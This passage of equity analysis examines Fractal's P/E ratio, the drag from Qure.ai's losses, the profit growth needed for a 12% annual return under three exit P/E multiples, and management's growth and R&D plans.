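Fractal's share of Qure.ai's losses raises the P/E. That share was ₹23 crore in the June quarter, about a quarter of what net profit would otherwise have been. Qure.ai's revenue grew 160% in that quarter, but only to ₹24 crore, so it is too early to assume the losses will soon disappear.

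A P/E of 51 still requires a good deal of growth. Suppose a buyer at ₹900 wants to earn 12% a year for five years, and Fractal pays no dividends. The share price then has to reach about ₹1,586. How much profit has to grow depends on the P/E that investors are willing to pay at the end:

yearly profit growth = 1.12 × (P/E now ÷ P/E in five years)^(1/5) − 1

The table uses three P/Es from the time of the offering as possible end points. Profit here means profit per share, so if Fractal issued new shares, its total profit would have to grow more.

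| P/E in five years | Growth needed, using reported profit | Growth needed, without the tax asset |
|---|---|---|
| 22, like the Nifty 50 | 29% a year | 33% a year |
| 35, like Happiest Minds | 17% a year | 21% a year |
| 48, like LatentView | 10% a year | 14% a year |

The middle row seems the most sensible, since P/Es usually fall as companies get larger and grow more slowly. Without the tax asset, profit would have to grow 21% a year. If revenue grew only 10% a year, net profit would have to rise from 8.8% of revenue to about 14%. That is possible, because Fractal reached 13.1% in the March quarter, with some help from one-off items. But it has not come close in either quarter since. If revenue grew at the 16.7% that Everest Group forecasts for the market, about 10.5% would be enough.

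Velamakanni is more optimistic about revenue. In March he told analysts that Fractal had grown about 30% a year for the past ten years and that he expected growth to accelerate. Growth has not exceeded 21% in any quarter since, even in rupees. In July he said that some of Fractal's older work, such as building dashboards and answering one-off questions about data, would disappear, but that new work would more than replace it.

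He also wants to raise research and development spending to as much as 10% of revenue, from 6.7% in the June quarter, which would leave less room for profit to grow. He has promised to raise it only as gross margin improves, but gross margin fell in the September quarter.
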